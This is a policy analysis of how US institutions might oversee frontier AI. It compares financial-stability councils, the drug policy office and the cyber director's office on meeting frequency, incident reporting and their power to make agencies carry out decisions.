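Governments do lose data of this kind. In 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans, though CISA found no evidence that they took any. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator with a seat on FSOC, disclosed that intruders had been reading its emails, some of which contained sensitive information about banks' finances. Some of the largest banks then sent it less information electronically. A theft can therefore make companies less willing to share information, especially if reporting is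 voluntary.

A council could lower the risk by collecting less. Developers would send a short notice within days, in a common format, saying what kind of model was involved, which safeguard failed and whether anyone outside the company was affected. They would have to preserve the detailed evidence on their own systems, where officials with subpoena power could inspect it. This would slow investigations, and a dishonest developer might tamper with the evidence before officials inspected it. But someone who stole the notices would learn that a safeguard had failed, not how to make it fail again, and the council could still see when two companies had the same problem in the same week.

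## Does it matter how often the members meet?

A council that won't meet for two months can do little with a notice that two developers had the same safeguard fail in the same week. But a council can meet often without deciding anything. FSOC has the best public record for checking whether more meetings bring more decisions, because the law sets a minimum number of meetings and the Treasury published FSOC's meeting counts for several years.

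| Body | Required meetings | Actual meetings |
|---|---|---|
| FSOC | Quarterly | 5 to 10 a year, where counts exist |
| FSOC's committee on company designations | Quarterly | None from December 2019 to July 2024 |
| White House AI Council (2023–2025) | No minimum | Every four to six weeks |
| EU AI Board | No minimum in the AI Act | About four a year |
| NSC principals and deputies | No minimum | No official yearly count |
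| Defense Department's AI Futures Steering Committee | Every three months | Unclear |

### Ten meetings or five

The next table shows FSOC's meetings, staff and main decisions. Most of the counts come from U.S. Treasury's *Budget in Brief* and from FSOC's budget requests, such as its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2024*. The figure for the first four years comes from *Written Statement of Patrick Pinschmidt* (2014), testimony to Congress by the Treasury official who ran the council's staff.

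| Period | Treasury secretary | Meetings | Full-time staff | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 – September 2014 | Geithner, then Lew | Over 40 | 23 in fiscal 2014 | Designated eight clearing systems and three companies; proposed money market reforms |
| 2014 | Lew | 10 | 23 | Designated MetLife |
| 2015 | Lew | 9 | 22 | No company designated or released |
| Fiscal 2016 | Lew | 10 | 22 | Released GE Capital |
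| Fiscal 2017 | Lew, then Mnuchin | 7 | 17 | Released AIG |
| Fiscal 2018 | Mnuchin | 7 | 13 | Freed one bank, Zions, from stricter supervision |
| Fiscal 2019 | Mnuchin | 5 | 14 | Released Prudential |
| Fiscal 2020 | Mnuchin | 5 | 15 | Adopted stricter guidance on designation |
| 2022 | Yellen | 8 | 17 | Published a report on digital assets; designated nobody |

FSOC met about ten times a year while it was designating companies. It met almost as often in 2015 and fiscal 2016 but designated no more, and it met eight times in 2022 without using its binding powers. Under Steven Mnuchin, it met less often but still released two companies from designation and rewrote its guidance. American Banker's *100 meetings in, has the Financial Stability Oversight Council found its footing?* marked the council's 100th meeting in 2022. By then the council had averaged eight or nine meetings a year, more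 than twice the minimum, and all four of its company designations had ended.

These figures can't show what extra meetings would have achieved. A crisis raises both numbers because it gives regulators more to discuss and more reason to act. An active Treasury secretary does the same. Decisions also require meetings, since FSOC must propose a designation, offer the company a hearing and then vote again.

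With so few years to compare, the year assigned to even one decision matters. FSOC's fiscal 2020 budget request lists the release of its last designated company, Prudential, under fiscal 2018, but the council released it in October 2018, which falls in fiscal 2019. A more informative approach would be to follow individual proposals through the minutes and count how many days each waited for a meeting.

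The Treasury's budget summary for fiscal 2022 gives the meeting count under the heading "Description of Performance", after stating that FSOC has no performance measures. The council's request for fiscal 2027 still lists no such measures.

### How long "quarterly" can be

A council required to meet at least once a quarter can still go almost six months between meetings, for example by meeting on January 1 and June 30.

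FSOC had a gap of this kind when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Mondo Visione's *U.S. Department Of The Treasury Financial Stability Oversight Council Update* (2020) lists minutes for meetings on December 4, 2019 and March 26, 2020, 113 days apart, with only a written vote on March 5 between them. By March 26, the run on money market funds and the Federal Reserve's rescue were well under way.

An earlier meeting might have changed nothing, since the Federal Reserve didn't need FSOC's permission to act and the agency heads could call each other. Still, the Treasury secretary or a majority of the members could have called a meeting at any time, and the list shows none until the worst of the panic had passed.

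### Who does the work in between

Most of a council's work happens outside its formal meetings. In 2014, according to Pinschmidt, FSOC's Deputies Committee of senior agency officials met every two weeks, and the agencies' staffs were in touch almost daily. The first three companies that FSOC designated sent it thousands of pages and met with the council or its staff dozens of times. FSOC's members voted after this work, so more frequent members' meetings would probably not have made the analysis much faster.

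The secretariat has more influence on speed than how often the members meet. GAO describes it as an office inside the Treasury that coordinates the staff committees and helps the chair. Trump's first administration halved its approved positions from 36 to 18, and one person told American Banker that the staff later had to ask for their old offices back. Nellie Liang, the Treasury official who oversaw the rebuilding, said that a small secretariat has to rely on people in other agencies, which "slows the process down" because most of them "have other daytime jobs".

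Working groups depend on the same few staff. FSOC re-established its Hedge Fund Working Group in March 2021, a year after officials had been unable to see which funds were selling Treasury bonds. In its budget request for fiscal 2023, FSOC warned that this group and others would need more staff to function as intended. Staff numbers more than doubled between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2024. In its request for fiscal 2026, FSOC planned to cut the secretariat to at most 19 people, although it later added three positions to its overall budget.

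Members can also make decisions without meeting. On January 6, 2025, all ten voting members of FSOC voted in writing for a resolution. The resolution only approved the minutes of the previous meeting, but the same method could work for an urgent question that the deputies had already prepared.

#### Heads and substitutes

A meeting can produce a decision only if the people in the room can commit their agencies. FSOC does fairly well on this. Eight of the voting members on the U.S. Treasury's list for the July 2026 meeting were agency heads or acting heads. The ninth was an acting deputy director of a division at the housing finance agency, who had delegated authority to act for the agency. The list has nobody in the tenth voting seat, which belongs to the insurance expert.

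A substitute without the authority to agree to new proposals has to take each one back to the office, which can delay a decision until the next meeting. If the council meets quarterly, that means a three-month delay unless the members settle the matter in writing.

Even an agency head may be unable to promise much, as the SEC's chair found with money market funds. The other SEC commissioners have no right to attend FSOC meetings, and some reportedly complained about this in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service. Keeping them out makes the meetings smaller, but the chair must then persuade people who missed the discussion.

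### A schedule written into law

Congress set a firmer timetable for the Defense Department's AI Futures Steering Committee. This is a committee within one department rather than an interagency body, but it has a similar problem, because the military services have their own budgets and priorities. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the law, which sets these dates:

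| Date | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | The defense secretary must have established the committee |
| At least every three months | The committee must meet |
| January 31, 2027 | The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress |
| December 31, 2027 | The committee's requirements and powers end |

The law names 13 posts, and the defense secretary can add other members from the department. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee together. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services, four under secretaries and the department's chief AI officer. These officials can commit their organizations, but they are extremely busy, and the law doesn't say whether they may send substitutes.

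The committee deals with AI more advanced than any that exists now, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental work. Members must forecast how such systems could develop, study what adversaries might do with them and write a policy for the department's own use of them. The policy must cover how commanders can override an AI system and what money, staff and infrastructure the department would need.

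The wording "not less frequently than once every three months" closes the gap in FSOC's quarterly rule. The committee should meet at least four times before the report is due if it first met by April 1, 2026, or at least three times if it took three months to hold its first meeting. That isn't many for six broad assignments, so the staff will presumably write most of the report and the members will review drafts.

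It is unclear whether the Pentagon set up the committee on time or how often it has met. The law doesn't require an announcement, minutes or a quorum, and it has no penalty for a missed meeting. It does require the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of the report, which is due 12 days before the Super Intelligence Force's report. If the published part gives the meeting dates, outsiders will be able to check whether the committee met on schedule.

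The end date is sensible because it keeps the committee from continuing with nothing to do. But the members must keep meeting for 11 months after the report is due, and the law doesn't require an update. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require the department to maintain activities, led by its chief AI officer, that include preparing for AGI. That work could keep the forecasts current after the committee ends.

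### How far AI moves between meetings

Suppose the best AI models can initially complete half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, and that the task length at which they succeed half the time doubles every 3.6 months.

After *m* months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6). The table applies this to several meeting intervals.

| Time between meetings | Growth | 27-hour tasks become |
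|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, like FSOC's deputies in 2014 | 1.09 times | About 30 hours |
| Five weeks, like the White House AI Council | 1.25 times | 34 hours |
| Three months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 120 days, the Super Intelligence Force's whole term | 2.1 times | 58 hours |
| One year | 10 times | About 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks |

At this rate, task length would grow about eightfold between the steering committee's report and its end date.

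A model that can work on software for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. Its ability to help someone make a pathogen might barely change, or might jump with a single release. New models also come out at intervals, so a council could see little change at two meetings and a great deal at the third. The figures are most useful as a warning about decisions that assume models' abilities will stay the same. If a council decided in January that models could not yet carry out some kind of attack on their own, it should not assume in April that this was still true.

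Meeting more often also helps only if the rest of the process is quick. If a problem can arise on any day, the average wait for the next meeting is about 45 days when meetings are quarterly and 15 days when they are monthly.

| Time agencies need after the meeting | Total with quarterly meetings | Total with monthly meetings | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 59 days | 29 days | 51% |
| 200 days | 245 days | 215 days | 12% |

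FSOC's designations were in the slow category, so monthly meetings would have made little difference to them. A decision to warn hospitals about a new kind of attack could be in the fast category.

The government's voluntary review of frontier models is too short for a council that meets quarterly. Each review lasts up to 30 days, and if reviews start at random times, only about one in three will include a quarterly meeting. In the rest, the developer could release the model before the members next met. CFIUS avoids this problem because each case has a legal deadline that runs from the start of the case.

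### Meetings triggered by events

A council could instead meet when certain events occur. These might include a test result above an agreed threshold, the theft of an AI model, or a developer's notice that it plans to publish a model's weights. The council's rules would have to name the official who must call the meeting and set a deadline, perhaps three days. They should also require each agency to send someone who can make commitments on its behalf.

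With 24 new frontier models a year, a rule that triggered a meeting for each one would bring the members together about every two weeks, and cabinet secretaries would soon send assistants instead. It would be more practical to have deputies meet on every trigger and send only their disagreements to the agency heads.

Some dangers also build up without any single event to trigger a meeting, such as banks' growing dependence on the same few AI models. Members are more likely to notice these if they meet regularly. FSOC's staff, for instance, brief its members on a quarterly monitor of financial stability, and the U.S. Treasury reports that the March 2026 briefing covered the effects of heavy investment in AI. A council on AI could use its quarterly meetings to hold similar reviews and to check whether its triggers for urgent meetings were out of date. It could also rehearse the urgent meetings,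 much as the Treasury did in 2026 with an interagency exercise on geopolitical risk.

The hardest part is deciding who controls what triggers a meeting. If FSOC's designation committee had met only for in-depth reviews of companies, as its auditors suggested, it would still have been idle from December 2019 to July 2024, because nobody started a review. An AI council would have the same problem if its chair decided which test results required a meeting, or if developers could delay the tests. It would be safer to let the agency that runs the tests call the meeting, and to let any member do so if a developer's results were late.

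## What makes agencies carry out what a council agrees?

After an urgent meeting, officials return to agencies with their own budgets, legal duties and backlogs, and may do little about what the members agreed. A council can use five kinds of authority to make agencies follow through: persuasion, closeness to the head of government, a duty to comply or explain, control over budgets, and binding power. These are listed from weakest to strongest in law, but the order is less clear in practice.

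### Persuasion and closeness

Before Britain left the European Union, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for risks to the whole British financial system, kept a public checklist of what had to happen to avoid disruption. Most items were for the government or private firms, which the committee could not compel to act. Bennett, Coppins and colleagues (2024), who work at the Bank, call the list an important way to focus attention in *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*. The claim is plausible because nearly everyone on the list wanted payments and insurance contracts to keep working, and mainly needed to know what was missing. Persuasion is much less effective when the recipient would rather not act, or when the advice doesn't say who should act, as with many of FSOC's nonbinding recommendations.

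An adviser who speaks for the president can get more done, but only while the president wants one. George W. Bush put one person in the White House in charge of coordinating cyber policy, and Barack Obama kept the position. The first Trump administration eliminated it in 2018, as Frazier recounts.

Closeness to the president can also defeat a formal process. Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein describe "Governance by Phone Call", in which someone with access to the president undoes what the agencies have prepared. This happened to the draft AI order of May 2026, although Congress had by then created a cyber office with its own statute.

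### Comply or explain in Europe

The EU set up a board in 2010 to warn of dangers to its financial system. The board cannot give orders, but governments and regulators that receive its recommendations must act or justify their inaction. The board then grades their responses and publishes the grades.

In 2019 the European Systemic Risk Board told six countries to reduce the risks from their housing markets. It later found that they had acted on 13 of its 18 detailed recommendations (European Systemic Risk Board, 2023). They had taken no action on four, and the board accepted the reasons for two of those. It could not assess the last one.

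Finland's experience suggests that repeated grading can get an agency to act. In 2021 the board's assessors found that Finland had only partially complied, because its supervisor had just urged lenders to be careful. After discussions with the assessors, the supervisor said it would probably recommend a limit. From January 2023 it advised lenders to keep a borrower's loan payments below 60% of net income, calculated at an interest rate of at least 6%. But household debt was also rising, which gave the supervisor reason to act apart from the grading.

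The Netherlands refused the board's recommendation to lower the maximum mortgage, then 100% of a home's value, because the governing coalition had agreed not to, for the sake of first-time buyers. The assessors found this explanation insufficient but still graded the country "largely compliant" overall, because the grade averages its scores on three recommendations. The refusal scored 0 for content and proportionality, which together make up seven-eighths of the mark, and 1 for proper reporting, which makes up the rest, for a total of 0.125. The Netherlands scored 1 on each of the other two recommendations, which brought its average to about 0.71. The "largely compliant" grade starts at about 0.65.

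The European Systemic Risk Board (2024) gives a well-explained refusal the same score as full compliance. It graded Germany "fully compliant" even though Germany set no limit on the size of mortgages relative to home values. Germany justified this with data from a single credit broker showing that lending had become more cautious. It had also made banks hold more capital, which was a substantial step, but the overall grade does not show that it declined one of the board's main requests.

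Top grades are common. A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation* (2024) reports that in another round, on capital buffers, every authority was either fully or largely compliant. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Summary Compliance report* (2026) covers a task closer to AI, in which three EU financial supervisors had to identify obstacles to a joint response to major cyberattacks. The assessors called the resulting study "rather theoretical" but still graded it "largely compliant". Most assessors come from national authorities, and although they don't grade their own authority, they know that colleagues from other authorities will.

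The most useful part of the system is therefore the published answer to each recommendation. An AI council could copy that and skip the overall grade. The council would need a way to handle secrets, since an agency might have to cite classified tests to explain a refusal. Congress could require agencies to give its intelligence committees a full explanation and publish a short one.

### Certifying budgets: the drug policy office

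Congress created the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy in 1988, when drug enforcement and treatment were spread across dozens of agencies. Each year the agencies show the office their drug budgets before submitting them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The director certifies in writing whether each budget is adequate to carry out the national drug strategy and, if it isn't, must say what would make it adequate.

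The best-known refusal came in November 1997, when the director, Barry McCaffrey, declined to certify the Pentagon's drug budget and demanded $141 million more. The Pentagon resisted but eventually agreed to part of the increase. Certification can therefore change a budget, at least when the director is willing to fight the defense secretary in public, which directors have seldom been. Some agencies may also raise their requests beforehand to avoid a refusal, and outsiders would not see those changes.

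There is little sign that certification changed the overall pattern of spending. During the 1990s the office promised in its strategies to put more emphasis on treatment, but roughly two-thirds of the money kept going to law enforcement and to stopping drugs from entering the country. Treatment later received a larger share. Certification had little to do with much of that growth, which came from public health insurance claims, paid as they arrive, and from money Congress added during the opioid epidemic.

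The power also depends on the office doing its own job. The office published no strategy in 2017 or 2018, and GAO concluded that it therefore had nothing to measure budgets against and could not certify them as the law required.

OMB and Congress still decide how much money an agency gets. Budget certification mainly forces an agency to notice when it has promised something without requesting the money. That would be useful for AI. The Treasury, for example, took on the clearinghouse for software flaws without specifically requesting funds for it, and a director with the power to certify budgets could have sent its budget back.

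### Orders: the Financial Policy Committee

The FPC can order a regulator to act, which none of the US bodies for AI can do. Parliament made it a statutory committee in 2013. Its 12 voting members are six Bank of England executives, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and five outsiders. The Bank's governor chairs it.

The committee can send recommendations to the FCA and to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, and both must comply or explain why they have not. It can also give them binding directions, but only to use tools that Parliament has approved in advance. A regulator that receives a direction must obey as soon as reasonably practicable and report on its progress.

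The committee has very rarely used its power to give directions. Between becoming a statutory body and September 2024, it made 24 recommendations but gave directions on only one subject, the leverage ratio, in 2015 and 2021. This ratio compares a bank's capital with everything the bank has at risk, however safe the bank considers those exposures. Over the same period, the committee never used its powers to order limits on home loans or extra capital for lending to particular sectors.

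The PRA did not visibly resist even the 2021 direction. *The UK leverage ratio framework* (Bank of England, 2021) shows that the FPC and the PRA jointly consulted the industry on extending the rules to more firms, and that the PRA thought the changes served its own aims. The PRA is part of the Bank, and some officials sit on both the PRA's governing committee and the FPC. The case therefore can't show whether the FPC could force an unwilling regulator to act.

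Agencies have carried out some of the committee's most important decisions under comply or explain alone. In 2014 it recommended that lenders make no more than 15% of new mortgages at 4.5 times the borrower's income or above. The PRA turned this into rules, perhaps because it agreed or because it knew that the committee might otherwise ask Parliament for the power to order the limit. An unused power can make a recommendation harder to refuse, though it is hard to tell how often.

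Binding power is most valuable when speed matters. The FPC itself sets the rate of one buffer of extra capital, which banks build up in good times. When the pandemic hit in 2020, the FPC cut that rate to zero with immediate effect.

If a council's decisions are binding, agencies have to carry out its mistakes too. In 2019 the committee decided that the buffer's normal rate should be 2% instead of 1%. A second buffer, in the leverage rules, is set at 35% of that rate, so for a purely British lender it would double from 0.35% to 0.7%. Regulators offset the increase in the main capital rules but not in the leverage rules, which therefore became stricter than intended. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) proposes to remove the second buffer, seven years after the decision. An AI council that could order every agency to use the same test for dangerous models would also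 need a quick way to correct the test.

### A cyber office with duties and few powers

James Langevin, the congressman who championed ONCD, wanted a director "with the policy and budgetary authority to reach across government". Congress gave the director less authority than that in the law it passed in January 2021. Under the law, the director is the president's principal adviser on cyber policy, and the office coordinates the national strategy, plans for major incidents and reports to Congress. The director also reviews agencies' cyber budgets and tells agency heads whether the budgets fit the strategy. The law leaves the agency heads' own authority unchanged.

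That year John Costello and Mark Montgomery warned that the office had "functions and responsibilities but few authorities" beyond those the president already had. Its influence would depend on the president's confidence in the director. A statute can't make a president listen to an adviser he doesn't trust. They also noted that Congress usually leaves presidents free to decide how to use their advisers, which helps explain the office's weak design.

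ONCD has partly made up for this by working with OMB, and the two offices have sent agencies joint instructions on cyber priorities for their budgets. This approach relies on OMB's power, so it works only when OMB agrees. ONCD is also limited by its staffing. The president's budget would keep 85 full-time positions while cutting $3 million. Horizon counted a few dozen people in mid-2026, which suggests that many of those positions were empty.

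Frazier proposes to model the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) on the US Trade Representative. Until the 1950s the State Department led trade negotiations, and Congress worried that diplomatic goals were shaping trade decisions. Congress created a special representative in 1962 and strengthened the post over the following two decades, until the law gave it "primary responsibility" for trade policy. Frazier would give the cyber director the same responsibility for cyber strategy, along with the lead in responding to new cyber risks. The office would also check that agencies' rules don't contradict each other and have more power to act on the strategy. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, whose 2020 report led to ONCD's creation, complains that the office can't oversee cyber spending across the government.

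| | Drug policy office | ONCD | US Trade Representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over other agencies' budgets | Certifies drug budgets | Reviews cyber budgets and gives advice | None |
| Main work of its own | Strategy; grants to local programs | Strategy and incident planning | Negotiating agreements; investigations that can lead to tariffs |

The table suggests a problem with comparing the cyber director to the trade representative. Other governments and companies need the trade representative's work, so they come to the office whether or not other departments like it. A new sentence about "primary responsibility" would not give the cyber director similar work. Even the trade representative can lose the lead, as happened in 2025 when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the leading role in talks with China. A year later, he overshadowed the cyber director on AI.

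The spending power looks like the more useful half of Frazier's proposal. If an agency had to get ONCD's approval for its cyber budget, it would have a reason to call the director even when the president wasn't paying attention.

### What people want to build for AI

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for extreme AI risks that listed several possible overseers, including an interagency body modeled on CFIUS. That December, they and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill that would have given oversight to a single office in the Commerce Department instead. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

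| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Romney and colleagues' bill, 2024 | A new office in Commerce | Review safeguards before release |
| Cantwell and Young's bill, 2024 | CAISI's predecessor, established by statute | Research, testing and voluntary standards |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | The Energy Department | Mandatory evaluation, with daily fines for refusing |
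| Mahmood, 2026 | CAISI, established by statute | More money and "interagency levers" |
| Mehta, 2026 | A clearinghouse run by the export control bureau and CAISI | Stricter controls on the most important developers |

Most of these sponsors would strengthen one agency rather than create a council, but they disagree about what the agency is for. Mahmood, writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, wants CAISI to look ahead so that the government can remove obstacles to AI as well as assess threats. His example is the shortage of electricity for data centers, which a small office could have predicted years earlier by tracking how much computing power developers used. Hawley and Blumenthal want an evaluator that developers can't refuse. A statute that only made CAISI permanent could satisfy Mahmood without giving the agency the power to make developers hand over a model.

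Mehta's proposal comes closest to combining FSOC with the FPC. Officials would designate "systemically important" AI developers, whose failure or compromise could harm the wider sector, and watch a public index of how fast the most capable models were advancing. When the index rose quickly, officials would be expected to tighten safeguards for every designated developer at once. They could decline, but they would have to respond to the index publicly, which would make inaction visible. Few existing bodies do this. However, the index would be much harder to calculate than the lending figures that bank regulators use.

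In 2023, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a market-based alternative in which licensed private regulators would compete to oversee developers, while the government set the goals and audited the regulators. This could bring in expertise that the government can't afford. But developers would be choosing who oversees them, which can reward leniency, as it did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Mehta thinks such regulators could send their reports to a public clearinghouse.

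### A council or a single agency?

Critics of councils say that shared decisions leave nobody to blame. The 2026 framework for testing frontier models, which puts nobody in charge, supports them. Defenders can reply that members can decide together and still assign the work to one of them. The FPC, for example, addresses each direction to a regulator, which then has to report back. Assigning the work to one member suits a defined task, such as testing a model for biological risks. It works less well for a judgment that needs several kinds of expertise, such as whether the model is safe to release, unless the council's chair has to sign the decision.

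A strong council raises the opposite worry, that the White House could use it to direct regulators Congress meant to be independent. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will, so a council would add less to his control than it once would. The danger to scientific findings is greater. If a council could tell CAISI what to test, its chair might also hint at the result he wanted. The British design has some protection against abuse, because Parliament approves each tool, the committee publishes a record of its decisions, and its recommendations can't single out a firm. An American law could likewise let a council order a test but forbid it from editing the findings.

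Industry influence is a problem for both single agencies and councils. A single agency that deals only with AI companies may come to adopt their views, whereas a council includes members who answer to banks, hospitals or the military. But if each council member has a veto, a company needs to win over only one well-placed member to block action.

Both would struggle to find experts who don't depend on the industry. Mahmood puts the top federal salary for most technical staff at $195,200, compared with more than $500,000 for a median software engineer in the AI industry. Among other remedies, he proposes a reserve of specialists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies, starting at the Pentagon. If CAISI did the same, it would gain people who understand frontier models, but some of them might be testing their employer's product or a rival's.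 Raising federal pay would cost more but create fewer conflicts of interest.

Others doubt that Congress should pass any new law. Sacks objected to the May order because reviews could slow American companies, and his objection applies to a law as well. This is a real drawback, and its size depends on how long reviews take and how many models they cover. A test written into law could also be out of date within a year, but Congress can avoid this by giving an agency the power to examine models and update the tests.

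The strongest argument for a single agency is about legal power. The FPC's directions reach banks because the PRA can write rules for banks, but no American agency can do the same for AI developers in general. Even a council with complete authority over its members would have to reach developers through export controls, government contracts and consumer law. Giving one agency the power to examine models and require safeguards would change more than letting a council command agencies that lack that power.

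That agency would still need help from the NSA, the Energy Department and the Treasury, and could get much of it through agreements with each. A council would become necessary if they refused, or if two of them wanted the agency to do opposite things. If Congress will pass only one law, it would probably do better to start with the agency and require the other departments to answer its requests by a set date.
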